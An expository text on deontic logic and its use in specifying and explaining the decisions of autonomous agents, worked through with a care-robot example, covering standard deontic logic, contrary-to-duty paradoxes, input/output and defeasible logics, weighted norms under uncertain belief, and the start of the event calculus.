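# Formal logics of obligation and the explanation of autonomous agents' decisions

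## Norms, formal logic and the explanation of a decision

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Philosophers developed it to analyse moral and legal reasoning, and computer scientists later adopted it to state what software and robots ought to do. Once an engineer has written a machine's duties as formulas, a program can prove what the machine ought to do in a given situation. The same proof can help explain the machine's behaviour. If a robot phones for help because a rule requires it, the rule and the facts that triggered it are a natural answer to why it did so.

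Formalisation translates ordinary language into formulas or rules, and verbalisation translates formulas, proofs or records of a program's run back into ordinary language. A mistake in either translation spoils the result, even if the logic is sound. For example, a correct proof from a badly translated rule yields a wrong duty.

### Agents and norms

*Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) uses a definition from a 1998 paper, in which an agent is a computer system that receives input from its surroundings and changes them by its actions. Under this definition, an agent is autonomous if it is "able to act without the direct intervention of humans" and controls its own actions and internal state.

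A care robot is a convenient example. The ALMI project, which works on assisted living at home, built a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook and watches for emergencies. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give a small set of rules for this robot. Two of them, in plain English and slightly simplified, are:

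- If the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user refuses.
- If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.

Each of these is a norm, a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, usually under a condition. An obligation is what the agent must do once the condition holds. The smoke rule is in force before the alarm sounds, but the robot has no obligation to call until then. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. An agent commits a violation when it fails to do what is obligatory or does what is forbidden. If the robot has not called within two minutes of the alarm, it has violated its obligation.

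Permission is harder to define. In the simplest sense, an action is permissible if no norm forbids it. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, point out that logicians now also distinguish explicit permissions and permissions that make an exception to an existing obligation. This distinction matters in the floor rule, where "unless" could mean that if the user refuses help, the robot is merely free not to call, or that it has a duty not to call. Calinescu and colleagues choose the stricter reading, a temporary prohibition on calling. Their exception applies whenever the user does not assent, so it also covers a user who is unconscious.

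Some norms, which Broersen and colleagues call constitutive, define what counts as what. An example would be a rule that a shake of the head counts as a refusal. This rule imposes no duty by itself, but the robot cannot apply the floor rule without a rule like it.

### Formulas, proofs and models

A formula is an expression built by strict grammatical rules, so it can be read in only one way. Letters such as p and q stand for statements, for instance "the robot calls emergency support". The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The formula p → q means "if p then q", but only in the sense that it is false when p is true and q is false, and true otherwise. A tautology, such as p ∨ ¬p, is a formula that is true no matter which of its letters are true.

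A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom, a premise, or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier formulas. A theorem is the last line of a proof that uses no premises. A model is a description of a situation exact enough to make every formula either true or false, and a formula is valid if it is true in every model. Mascardi and colleagues explain that a computer can therefore test a design in two ways. It can search for a proof that the system meets its specification, or check whether the required formula is true in a model of the system.

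Norms fit this scheme awkwardly, because a norm such as "Call emergency support!" is neither true nor false. According to Broersen and colleagues, the usual solution is to apply the logic to statements about norms. The statement "Under these rules, the robot ought to call" describes a normative situation, so it can be true or false even if the rule itself is neither. The formulas that follow are descriptions of this kind.

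### Standard deontic logic

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published a formal logic of "ought" in 1926, but it failed because it implied that whatever ought to be the case is the case. The modern subject began with a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. *Deontic Logic* (1956), a reprint of that paper, takes permission as its only undefined notion. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is not permitted. An act is indifferent if both it and its omission are permitted, like smoking in a smoking compartment.

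In that system the letters stood for kinds of act, such as theft or smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* notes that this made it impossible to write the formula for a violation, "p is obligatory and p is not the case", because the name of an act is not a statement. Other logicians soon let the letters stand for statements instead, and von Wright followed them. The result was standard deontic logic, in which Op means "it ought to be that p". Most presentations take O as basic and define the other two operators from it.

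| Formula | Reading | Definition | True when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op | it is obligatory that p | basic | p is true in every ideal world |
| Pp | it is permissible that p | ¬O¬p | p is true in at least one ideal world |
| Fp | it is forbidden that p | O¬p | p is true in no ideal world |

The last column relies on possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might be. For each world, the model identifies one or more ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory in the original world is true. The original world need not be one of them.

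In a small example model, the smoke alarm has sounded in world a, two minutes have passed, and the robot has not called. Two worlds are ideal from the standpoint of a. The robot called in both, but told the user about the call in only one. If c stands for "the robot calls" and t for "the robot tells the user", then Oc is true at a because c is true in both ideal worlds. Pt and P¬t are both true, so telling the user is optional. Since c is false at a, Oc ∧ ¬c is true there, which means the robot has violated an obligation. Logics of necessity usually include the principle that whatever is necessary is true. Standard deontic logic must omit the corresponding principle, Op → p, because otherwise no agent could break a rule.

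The axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists them, are all tautologies together with two principles about obligation:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- Op → ¬O¬p

The logic also has two rules of inference: modus ponens, which allows the step from p and p → q to q, and necessitation, which allows the step from any theorem p to Op.

Under the axiom O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, suppose it ought to be that if the robot calls, it gives the address, and it ought to be that the robot calls. Then it ought to be that the robot gives the address. In terms of worlds, if p → q and p are both true in every ideal world, so is q.

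The axiom Op → ¬O¬p excludes conflicts of duty. It holds because there is always at least one ideal world. If Op and O¬p were both true, p and ¬p would both have to be true in that world, which is impossible. This is a substantial restriction for designers, because human rule-makers do issue conflicting rules. The robot's two rules, for example, can clash when a user who has refused help is on the floor and the smoke alarm goes off. Entering both resulting duties, Oc and O¬c, into standard deontic logic produces a contradiction, from which classical logic can derive any formula, including, for every action, that the robot ought to perform it and that it ought not to.

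Necessitation makes every theorem obligatory, so it ought to be that it rains or does not rain. Von Wright saw no logical ground for accepting this and left necessitation out of the original system. Its defenders mostly value its convenience, since with it deontic logic becomes a normal modal logic, and that family is well studied. A duty to make a tautology true requires no action from a robot, but necessitation combined with the first axiom has more substantive consequences, one of which can be shown in a short proof.

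The result is this: if p → q is a theorem, then Op → Oq is a theorem.

1. p → q (a theorem, by hypothesis)
2. O(p → q) (from line 1, by necessitation)
3. O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) (axiom)
4. Op → Oq (from lines 2 and 3, by modus ponens)

If p is c ∧ t and q is c, then p → q is the tautology (c ∧ t) → c, so O(c ∧ t) → Oc is a theorem. This means that a robot that ought to call and tell the user ought to call. That seems right, and a machine that could not draw this inference would be of little use.

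The proof requires p → q to be a theorem, not merely true. Suppose that in this household the dog barks whenever the robot makes a call. Then "if the robot calls, the dog barks" is true but is not a theorem, so necessitation does not apply to it. The robot's duty to call therefore does not imply that the dog ought to bark, since the dog may be quiet in some ideal world.

The same four lines also allow inferences that few people would accept, and these are among the paradoxes that led logicians to repair or replace the system. Broersen and colleagues call the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because the field no longer treats the system as the standard. Logicians still use it as a benchmark, and later logics are easiest to describe by what they change in it.

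### Conclusions that new facts can withdraw

A robot that reasons by classical proof has difficulty with exceptions as well as with conflicts between norms, and exceptions arise even with a single rule. Suppose the robot finds the user on the floor and concludes that it ought to call someone. Then the user says, "I'm fine, don't call anyone." The robot should now drop its conclusion, although nothing it believed before was false.

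Classical logic cannot do this because it has a property called monotony, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. Each line of a proof depends only on axioms, given premises and earlier lines, so adding a premise leaves the proof intact. This suits mathematics, where a theorem about prime numbers should still hold when further theorems are discovered. But it also means that the robot can still prove "I ought to call" after the user has refused. If the refusal also yields a duty not to call, the robot again faces the contradiction between Oc and O¬c.

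Writing the exception into the condition, as in "if the user is on the floor and has not refused, call", helps less than it seems to, because the robot must then prove that the user has not refused before it can conclude anything. In classical logic, hearing no refusal does not prove that there was none. Every further exception, such as a paramedic already in the room, would require rewriting the rule and proving one more thing.

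Non-monotonic logics let a reasoner draw a conclusion by default and retract it later. Their basic tool is the defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the standard example of a bird called Tweety. Birds usually fly, so Tweety presumably flies, but a reasoner who learns that Tweety is a penguin retracts that conclusion. Many of these logics let a more specific rule override a more general one, so the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds. In law, a higher-ranking or later statute may prevail instead. Where nothing ranks two conflicting rules, a sceptical reasoner draws neither conclusion, which is prudent when there is time to wait but less so when a robot must act within minutes.

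Researchers are still working on combining default reasoning with obligation. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) applies defaults to the factual conditions on which obligations and permissions depend, so that a duty can rest on what is normally the case. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), whether a norm applies can depend on what the agent believes. This suits a robot, which can only form a belief from its camera images that someone has fallen. The same paper describes deontic logics as still the main tool for formalising norms.

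### Three questions about a decision

Suppose the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support a minute later, and the user's daughter asks why. She may want to know which norm applied, why the robot called instead of doing something else, or whether the reason it gives is the one that led to the call. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

Logic is best suited to explaining which norm applied. A proof of "the robot ought to call" uses the smoke rule and the fact that the alarm sounded. If the rules are defeasible, the proof can also record that no exception overrode the smoke rule. To answer the daughter, a program has to select the relevant lines of the proof and put them into English.

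The daughter may really be asking why the robot called emergency support rather than her. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) builds on the psychologist Denis Hilton's view that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". A contrastive explanation answers such a question by comparing what the agent did with an alternative. The explainer supposes that the agent had chosen the alternative and looks for what would have gone wrong. If the robot had called only the daughter, it would have violated the smoke rule. If it had called emergency support and then the daughter, it would have violated nothing, so the smoke rule cannot explain why she got no call at all. The reason must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the robot's goals or in the fact that nobody gave it her number.

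Whether the stated reason is the real one is the hardest question to answer from formulas alone. Merhout and Inclezan adopt the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should say only what is true to the best of their knowledge. But a true statement about the rules may not give the real reason for a decision. For example, the robot's camera might mistake a coat on the floor for the user, and the robot might call because of the supposed fall, just as the smoke alarm happened to sound. It would be true that the smoke rule required a call and that not calling would have violated it, but neither fact would be the reason for the call. A technician who relied on them would leave the faulty camera unrepaired.

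How well a proof explains a robot's decision depends on whether the robot used the proof to decide. If the robot derives its duty by proof and acts on the result, the proof records how it decided. If a learned component chooses the action and a separate program later works out which rules it satisfied, the proof shows that the action complied with those rules but not why it was chosen. Calinescu and colleagues propose an arrangement between these two, in which developers use the rules to label training examples and also enforce them as guardrails on the robot's actions. When a guardrail blocks a call, the rule behind it explains why no call was made. When the robot calls without a guardrail intervening, the rule may have shaped the decision through training, but citing the rule does not prove that it did.

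## When a duty has been broken: paradoxes and repaired logics

A robot with sensible rules can still break one of them, for example because the phone line is down or it hears the smoke alarm too late. Its designer will therefore want a rule for what it should do next, such as "if you missed the call, alert the carer". This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only because the agent has broken another. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, you promise to help a friend on Friday, and if you don't, you ought to apologise on Saturday.

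Standard deontic logic has trouble with such rules. It derives duties from ideal worlds, none of which contains a missed call, so it can't be used to work out what to do after one. A reasonable rule about the aftermath can also contradict the earlier rules, which would make the robot's reasoning useless when the kitchen might be on fire. Broersen and colleagues consider reasoning about violations key to systems of autonomous agents, because such agents can decide to violate a norm as well as to follow it.

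### Chisholm's example

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known example in 1963. In it, Jones's neighbours need help. Let g stand for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

- It ought to be that Jones goes: Og
- It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t)
- If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t
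- Jones does not go: ¬g

In English these four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. In standard deontic logic they produce a contradiction:

1. O(g → t) → (Og → Ot) (axiom)
2. Ot (from line 1, O(g → t) and Og, by modus ponens twice)
3. O¬t (from ¬g → O¬t and ¬g, by modus ponens)
4. Ot → ¬O¬t (axiom)
5. ¬O¬t (from lines 2 and 4, by modus ponens)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Line 2 depends on the axiom that carries obligation across a conditional. Logicians call this kind of step deontic detachment, because it derives a further duty from a duty and a conditional duty. Line 3 needs only modus ponens. This step is factual detachment, which derives a duty from a fact and a conditional duty. Line 5 depends on the axiom that excludes conflicts.

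The formulas for the second and third sentences put O in different places, although the English sentences look alike. Making them uniform removes the contradiction but makes one of Chisholm's independent sentences redundant. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og alone, because g → (¬g → ¬t) is a tautology. O(¬g → t) follows from Og in the same way, so a formula of this kind cannot express the advice to keep quiet. If the second sentence becomes g → Ot, it follows from ¬g, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. According to Paul McNamara and Frederik Van De Putte's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in November 2026, logicians now almost universally agree that no combination of a one-place O and the ordinary conditional can express the third sentence.

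Another option is to drop the axiom against conflicts and let Jones have both duties. This is not enough by itself, because in any normal modal logic Ot and O¬t together yield O(t ∧ ¬t). Everything follows from t ∧ ¬t, so everything becomes obligatory. Logicians have built weaker systems in which a conflict does not make everything obligatory, and they are useful for real dilemmas, such as two promises that cannot both be kept. But Jones has no dilemma, because if he is not going, he should not say that he is.

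### The gentle murderer

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published an example that leads to a contradiction in a different way. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if Smith does kill him, Smith ought to do it gently. Let k stand for "Smith kills Jones" and s for "Smith acts gently".

1. O¬k (premise)
2. k → O(k ∧ s) (premise)
3. k (premise)
4. O(k ∧ s) (from lines 2 and 3, by modus ponens)
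5. (k ∧ s) → k (tautology)
6. O(k ∧ s) → Ok (from line 5, by inheritance)
7. Ok (from lines 4 and 6, by modus ponens)
8. Ok → ¬O¬k (axiom)
9. ¬O¬k (from lines 7 and 8, by modus ponens)

Inheritance, proved in the previous section, is the rule that if p → q is a theorem, so is Op → Oq. Killing gently implies killing, so a duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill, which contradicts line 1. *Deontic Explanations* (van der Torre, 2022) gives two ways to avoid the contradiction, by giving up either the factual detachment in line 4 or the inheritance in line 6.

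Both repairs block useful inferences. Without factual detachment, we can never derive an actual duty for Smith from the rule about gentleness. Without inheritance, a robot that ought to call and tell the user can no longer conclude that it ought to call. There is a separate reason to distrust inheritance, however. It also lets us infer "the letter ought to be mailed or burned" from "the letter ought to be mailed", which is known as Ross's paradox. Some logicians defend this inference as valid but odd to say, while others reject inheritance.

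*Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* (Kowalski and Satoh, 2018) repeats an objection by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot that a neglect of time does not explain all of these puzzles. Jones's duty to go might lapse once it is too late, and the duty to keep quiet might then take its place. But Forrester's example involves no change of state. Smith's killing and its gentleness happen together, so there is no moment at which one duty could give way to the other.

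### Duties in the best remaining worlds

One repair replaces O with a dyadic (two-place) operator, where O(q|p) means "if p, it ought to be that q". In Bengt Hansson's 1969 version, a model ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q|p) is true if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. An unconditional duty Oq is short for O(q|⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so Oq is true if q is true in all the best worlds overall.

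Chisholm's sentences become O(g|⊤), O(t|g), O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g. Van der Torre ranks the four possible situations as follows:

| Rank | What Jones does | Norms broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes and tells | none |
| 2 | goes without telling | tell if you go |
| 3 | stays and does not tell | go |
| 4 | stays but tells | go; do not tell if you stay |

All three duties hold in this model. Jones goes in the best situation overall, he tells in the best situation where he goes, and he does not tell in the best situation where he stays. He may in fact be in the third situation without contradiction. The order of the second and third situations makes no difference. Forrester's example is no longer paradoxical either. Gentle killing is the best kind of killing, so O(k ∧ s|k) is true, and inheritance yields only the trivial O(k|k), which means that Smith kills in the best worlds where he kills.

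The main cost is that factual detachment fails. From ¬g and O(¬t|¬g) it does not follow that O¬t, because Jones still goes and tells in the best worlds overall. The rules are consistent, but a robot needs to know what to do now. Many logicians therefore allow a restricted form of detachment:

- □p ∧ O(q|p) → Oq

Here □p means that p is settled, for instance because it is too late to change. Once the deadline for the call has passed, the robot can derive a plain duty to alert the carer. Before then, it cannot derive that duty merely from a prediction that it will miss the call. This seems right for Smith too, who ought to refrain from killing while he still can.

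A rival group of logicians keeps unrestricted factual detachment and gives up deontic detachment. They write the conditional duty as p ⇒ Oq, where ⇒ is a stronger conditional than →. On their view, we cannot infer what Jones ought to do in actual circumstances from what he ought to do in ideal ones. This is plausible for Jones but hard to accept for Smith, who would have a duty to kill gently merely because he will kill, even though he could still refrain.

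Dyadic logic also does not distinguish exceptions from violations. Suppose the robot ought to call if the user is on the floor, but ought not to call if the user is on the floor and has refused help. In the best worlds where the user is on the floor, the robot calls. If the user had refused help in one of these worlds, it would also be among the best worlds with a fall and a refusal, where the robot does not call. The robot cannot both call and not call, so the user refuses in none of the best worlds. This means that a user on the floor ought not to refuse help, which the designer did not intend. Kowalski and Satoh give an example with the same structure, in which a rule against eating with your fingers, with an exception for cold asparagus, implies that you ought not to be served asparagus.

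Some objections concern the operator itself. Van der Torre and Tan point out that contrary-to-duty paradoxes also arise in dyadic deontic logic. Linguists object that O(q|p) treats "if" and "ought" as one idiom, although each word has its own meaning. In Angelika Kratzer's influential theory, the if-clause instead narrows the set of worlds being considered, and "ought" then selects the best of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two approaches support nearly the same inferences, so the choice matters more for translating English than for proving duties.

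### Norms as pairs without truth values

Input/output logic starts from a more basic problem, known as Jørgensen's dilemma. In 1937 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen observed that commands are neither true nor false, whereas logic is usually about which truths follow from which. Yet some commands do seem to follow from others. For example, if you must answer all alarms and this is an alarm, you must answer it.

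According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual response is to reason about statements that describe norms, but this does not explain how a set of norms makes such a statement true. For example, if the norms require p and also require q, do they require p ∧ q?

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre proposed input/output logic in 2000, and it makes the answer an explicit choice. A norm is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires under that condition. The pair has no truth value. The reasoner puts in the facts, and the logic puts out the obligations. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the rules that derive new pairs from given ones:

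| Rule | Given | Derive |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the input (SI) | (a, x), and b implies a | (b, x) |
| Weakening the output (WO) | (a, x), and x implies y | (a, y) |
| Conjunction of output (AND) | (a, x) and (a, y) | (a, x ∧ y) |
| Disjunction of input (OR) | (a, x) and (b, x) | (a ∨ b, x) |
| Cumulative transitivity (CT) | (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) | (a, y) |

A designer can adopt some of these rules and leave out others. Leaving out CT, for example, avoids a contradiction in Chisholm's case, where the norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t) and the input is ¬g. With only SI, WO and AND, the output includes g and ¬t, so Jones ought to have gone, and he ought not to say that he is coming. The norm (g, t) does not apply, because g is an obligation here and not a fact. If the designer adds CT, which is deontic detachment under another name, the first two norms yield (⊤, t), and the output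 contains both t and ¬t.

CT causes trouble even without a violation. In an example from Wiles, one norm requires daily exercise, and another requires anyone who exercises daily to eat a lot. CT then yields a duty to eat a lot, even for someone who never exercises. A modified rule, aggregative cumulative transitivity, derives (a, x ∧ y) instead of (a, y), so the duty is to exercise and eat a lot. This helps only if the designer also drops WO, which would otherwise derive "eat a lot" from "exercise and eat a lot".

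In Forrester's example, with the norms (⊤, ¬k) and (k, k ∧ s) and the input k, AND produces the impossible requirement ¬k ∧ k ∧ s. In 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added constraints to deal with such cases. The reasoner considers only sets of norms whose output is compatible with the facts, and makes each set as large as possible. Once Smith kills, the norm against killing is excluded and the norm about gentleness remains. This gives sensible advice about what to do next, but the duty that Smith broke no longer appears in the output. A program that must also report violations has to record that duty separately.

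Input/output logic suits explanation in one respect, because each norm remains a separate item that the program can cite. Van der Torre counts this among the advantages of rule-based systems in general, along with the ease of adding exceptions. However, input/output logic loses expressive power. Since an obligation is by definition an output, it is unclear how to combine it with other statements, as in "murder is wrong and sometimes happens", or how to nest it, as in "it is permissible that it is obligatory that p". It is also hard to combine the approach with logics of knowledge or agency. Implementations can also be incomplete. Wiles's, written in the commercial programming language Wolfram Language, covers the basic rules but not reasoning after a violation, where he thinks the formal machinery is needed most.

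### Rules that defeat other rules

Defeasible deontic logic applies the defeasible rules of the previous section to obligations. A typical rule has the form

r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ₒ x

where r is the rule's name, a₁ to aₙ are its conditions, and x is what it normally makes obligatory. The conclusion is a single statement or its negation. Most systems also have strict rules, which admit no exceptions, and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. A superiority relation, written r > s, settles which of two rules wins when their conclusions conflict.

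To prove Ox, a program works as follows:

1. It finds an applicable rule for x, meaning one whose conditions are all given or already proved.
2. It lists every rule for ¬x.
3. It rebuts each of these opposing rules, either by showing that one of its conditions cannot be proved or by finding an applicable rule for x that is superior to it.

If one opposing rule survives, the proof fails. So when two applicable rules conflict and neither is superior, the program proves neither duty, which is the sceptical policy described earlier. The method is also fast. Michael Maher showed in 2001 that, for the basic logic without variables, it runs in time proportional to the size of the rule set.

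Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo introduced a connective, ⊗, for contrary-to-duty obligations in 2006. The conclusion x ⊗ y means that x is obligatory and that, if the agent violates the first obligation, y is obligatory as a second best. To prove Oy, the program must prove Ox, establish that x is false, and then rebut any rules against y in the usual way.

A logic needs both the superiority relation, to handle exceptions, and the ⊗ connective, to handle violations. Van der Torre illustrates this with regulations for holiday cottages from a 1997 paper by Prakken and Sergot. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has done nothing wrong, because the permission defeats the ban. An owner inland who puts up a white fence has followed the colour rule but still violated the ban,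 and must pay any fine for that. If a program treated the colour rule as an exception to the ban, the inland owner would escape the fine.

The same distinction matters for the care robot. As an illustration, suppose its designer adds the contrary-to-duty rule about the carer and writes the following, where c stands for "the robot calls emergency support in time" and a for "the robot alerts the carer":

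- r₁: floor ⇒ₒ c ⊗ a
- r₂: floor, refused ⇒ₒ ¬c
- r₃: smoke ⇒ₒ c ⊗ a
- r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₂

The superiority relation means that a refusal overrides the floor rule, but smoke overrides the refusal. In each of the following situations the robot has made no call:

| Situation | Duty about the call | Duty to alert the carer |
|---|---|---|
| User on the floor, no refusal, no smoke | Oc, violated | yes |
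| User on the floor, refused help, no smoke | O¬c, fulfilled | no |
| User on the floor, refused help, smoke | Oc, violated | yes |

In the last situation, the program starts from r₃, which is applicable because there is smoke. The only opposing rule, r₂, is also applicable, but r₃ is superior to it, so the program proves Oc. Since the robot did not call and no rule forbids it to alert the carer, the program also proves Oa. Oc remains proved alongside Oa without contradiction, because ¬c is a fact and not a duty. If the user asks why the carer came, the program can cite both the original duty and its violation. In the second situation, it can explain that the carer got no alert because the robot was right not to call.

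The illustration also shows how much the designer has to supply. The logic does not imply that smoke should override a refusal, so the designer must specify this. Since c means a call in time, these rules also leave open whether the robot should still call late. A designer who wants a late call must add another rule.

Because its rules are simple, the logic also does not derive every consequence of a duty. This lets it avoid Forrester's contradiction. From ¬k ⊗ s, the program proves that Smith ought not to kill and, once Smith does, that Smith ought to be gentle. But the program misses useful consequences unless someone writes rules for them.

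### Obligations as the best way to meet goals

Kowalski and Satoh use abductive logic programming, with no deontic operator in their rules. Abduction usually means inferring events or facts that would explain an observation, such as a fire that would explain smoke. Here the same procedure also searches for actions that would make a goal true.

A problem has four parts: a logic program that represents the agent's beliefs, a set of goals in ordinary logic, a set of assumptions the agent may add (including its possible actions), and a preference order over the resulting models. The agent must choose assumptions that make all the goals true, such that no other choice leads to a better model. An obligation Op follows if p is true in all the best models that satisfy the goals.

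Goals in this system are strict, so the designer must write the possibility of violation into them. Chisholm's example becomes three goals, each with a sanction as the inferior alternative:

- g ∨ s₁
- (g → t) ∨ s₂
- (¬g → ¬t) ∨ s₃

Models with fewer sanctions are better. In the best model, Jones goes and tells and there are no sanctions, so Og and Ot follow. If Jones does not go, the program removes g from the available assumptions. In the best remaining model, s₁ is true and Jones does not tell, so O¬t follows instead of Ot. Forrester's example works the same way, with a penalty for killing and a severe penalty for killing violently.

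Ross's paradox is much less of a problem here. It still follows that the letter ought to be mailed or burned, but no best model includes burning it, so an agent that looks for a best model will never burn the letter. Kowalski and Satoh conclude that deontic logic has focused too much on what follows from obligations and too little on how to satisfy them.

However, their definition has the awkward result that whatever the agent can no longer avoid counts as obligatory, because it is true in all the best remaining models. Once Jones has failed to go, it follows that he ought not to go. Kowalski and Satoh admit that a similar result, in which a robbery victim ought to have been robbed, is unintuitive. They reply that nobody has to do anything to bring about what is already true. This is a good answer for an agent choosing its next action, but less satisfactory for someone who asks afterwards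 what the agent ought to have done, because the original duty remains in the model only as the sanction s₁.

The approach also restricts the language, excluding nested obligations and mixed formulas such as p → Oq. In return, keeping the preferences separate from the goals lets a program use standard optimisation methods. With these, a robot that has two minutes to respond can find an acceptable plan quickly, look for a better one while time remains, and act on the best it has found.

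### Weighing violations under uncertain beliefs

The October 2026 paper *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, by Thorsten Engesser and Agata Ciabattoni, also treats the choice of an action as an optimisation problem, but keeps explicit norms and adds beliefs ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Engesser and Ciabattoni want a logic simple enough for practical use, so they allow O and F to apply only to simple statements and to other norms. O(p ∨ q) is therefore not a formula, which rules out Ross's paradox.

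The designer writes each conditional norm explicitly, as in **O**(x|p) for "x is obligatory given p". This is not shorthand for p → Ox, which would be true whenever p was false. Nor does it depend on a ranking of worlds, as in dyadic logic. Its main axiom is factual detachment:

- **O**(x|p) ∧ p → Ox

Prohibitions, written **F**(x|p), work the same way. If x is both obligatory and forbidden, the logic produces no contradiction, so the agent can still reason about which norm to break.

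The logic can distinguish norms that depend on what the agent believes from norms that depend on what it merely considers possible. In the paper's example, an autonomous car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, unless there is a cyclist on its right. The rule "Do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist" is weak because it does not apply to a car that is unsure. "Do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist" covers that case as well.

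Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the option with the lowest total weight of violations. When it is uncertain, it assumes the worst case that its beliefs allow. Suppose failing to make way has weight 1, moving into a cyclist's path has weight 2, and the car does not know whether there is a cyclist. Moving right to make way could lead to a violation of weight 2, whereas staying put leads to one of weight 1, so the car should stay put. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving right would have violated no norm, so the best decision given the car's beliefs differs from the best decision given the facts.

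Weights also handle contrary-to-duty obligations. If the robot misses the call, it incurs the same penalty for that violation whatever it does next. If it then fails to alert the carer, it incurs a second penalty, so breaking both norms is worse than breaking only the first, whatever the two weights are. But Engesser and Ciabattoni warn that when several norms interact, the designer must choose the weights with care. Since the penalties add up, enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one.

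Under certain conditions, a program can find the best decision by translating the problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with hard and soft logical clauses. A solution must satisfy all the hard clauses, and the best solution has the lowest total weight of unsatisfied soft clauses. For each norm n, the translation introduces a letter zₙ, a hard constraint that makes zₙ true exactly when the agent violates n, and a soft clause ¬zₙ with the norm's weight. Existing solvers can then do the search.

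Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that this translation is efficient and correct if two conditions hold. First, there must be at least one option, and every option must be logically compatible with the facts, norms and beliefs. Second, the agent's choices and beliefs must determine whether each norm exists, whether its condition holds and whether the agent complies with it. The solution is then the best decision given the agent's beliefs. It is also the best decision given the facts if the agent's beliefs about matters outside its control are correct.

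The condition about beliefs is easier to meet if the designer rewrites the norms. The car's first norm becomes "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist", and its second becomes "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". A car that is unsure about the cyclist now violates nothing by staying put, even if the road is clear. The two perspectives agree, but partly because the new norms no longer count an unnecessary delay as a violation, even though it holds up the emergency vehicle just as long as before.

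Correct beliefs are harder to guarantee. A care robot that mistakes a coat for a fallen user can make the best decision given its beliefs and still make an unnecessary call. As of October 2026, Engesser and Ciabattoni had not implemented the translation into MaxSAT, so there is no evidence of how well it scales to large sets of norms.

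## The event calculus: duties that begin, end and expire over time

Under the floor rule, the care robot must call emergency support within four minutes of a fall. If the user fell a moment ago, the robot still has time. If it has already called, it has nothing left to do, and if five minutes have passed without a call, it has broken the rule. Standard deontic logic cannot distinguish these cases because its models do not represent time. Let c stand for "the robot calls within four minutes of the fall". The robot makes that call in every ideal world, so Oc is true just after the fall and remains true after the robot has called or the four minutes have run out. Dyadic logic comes closer with its operator for what is settled, but it does not represent when something becomes settled.

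Engineers who need to know which duties hold at each minute often start from a logic of time instead and represent duties inside it. Many use the event calculus, which derives what is true at each time from a record of events and rules about what those events start and stop.

### Events, fluents and inertia

Kowalski and Sergot (1986), in *A logic-based calculus of events*, introduced the event calculus as a way to reason about events in logic programs, especially for databases. The designer supplies rules that describe the effects of each kind of event. A second input, the narrative, lists what happened and when. From these the calculus derives which fluents hold at each time, a fluent being a property whose truth or value can change, such as "the user is on the floor". Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, presents a simple version with these formulas:

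| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Happens(e, t) | event e occurs at time t |
| Initiates(e, f, t) | if e occurs at t, fluent f holds afterwards |
| Terminates(e, f, t) | if e occurs at t, fluent f stops holding afterwards |
| HoldsAt(f, t) | fluent f holds at time t |
| Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) | some event between t₁ and t₂ terminates f |

Two axioms do most of the work. The arrow ← means "if":

- HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(e, t₁) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂)
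- Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) ↔ for some e and t, Happens(e, t) ∧ t₁ < t < t₂ ∧ Terminates(e, f, t)

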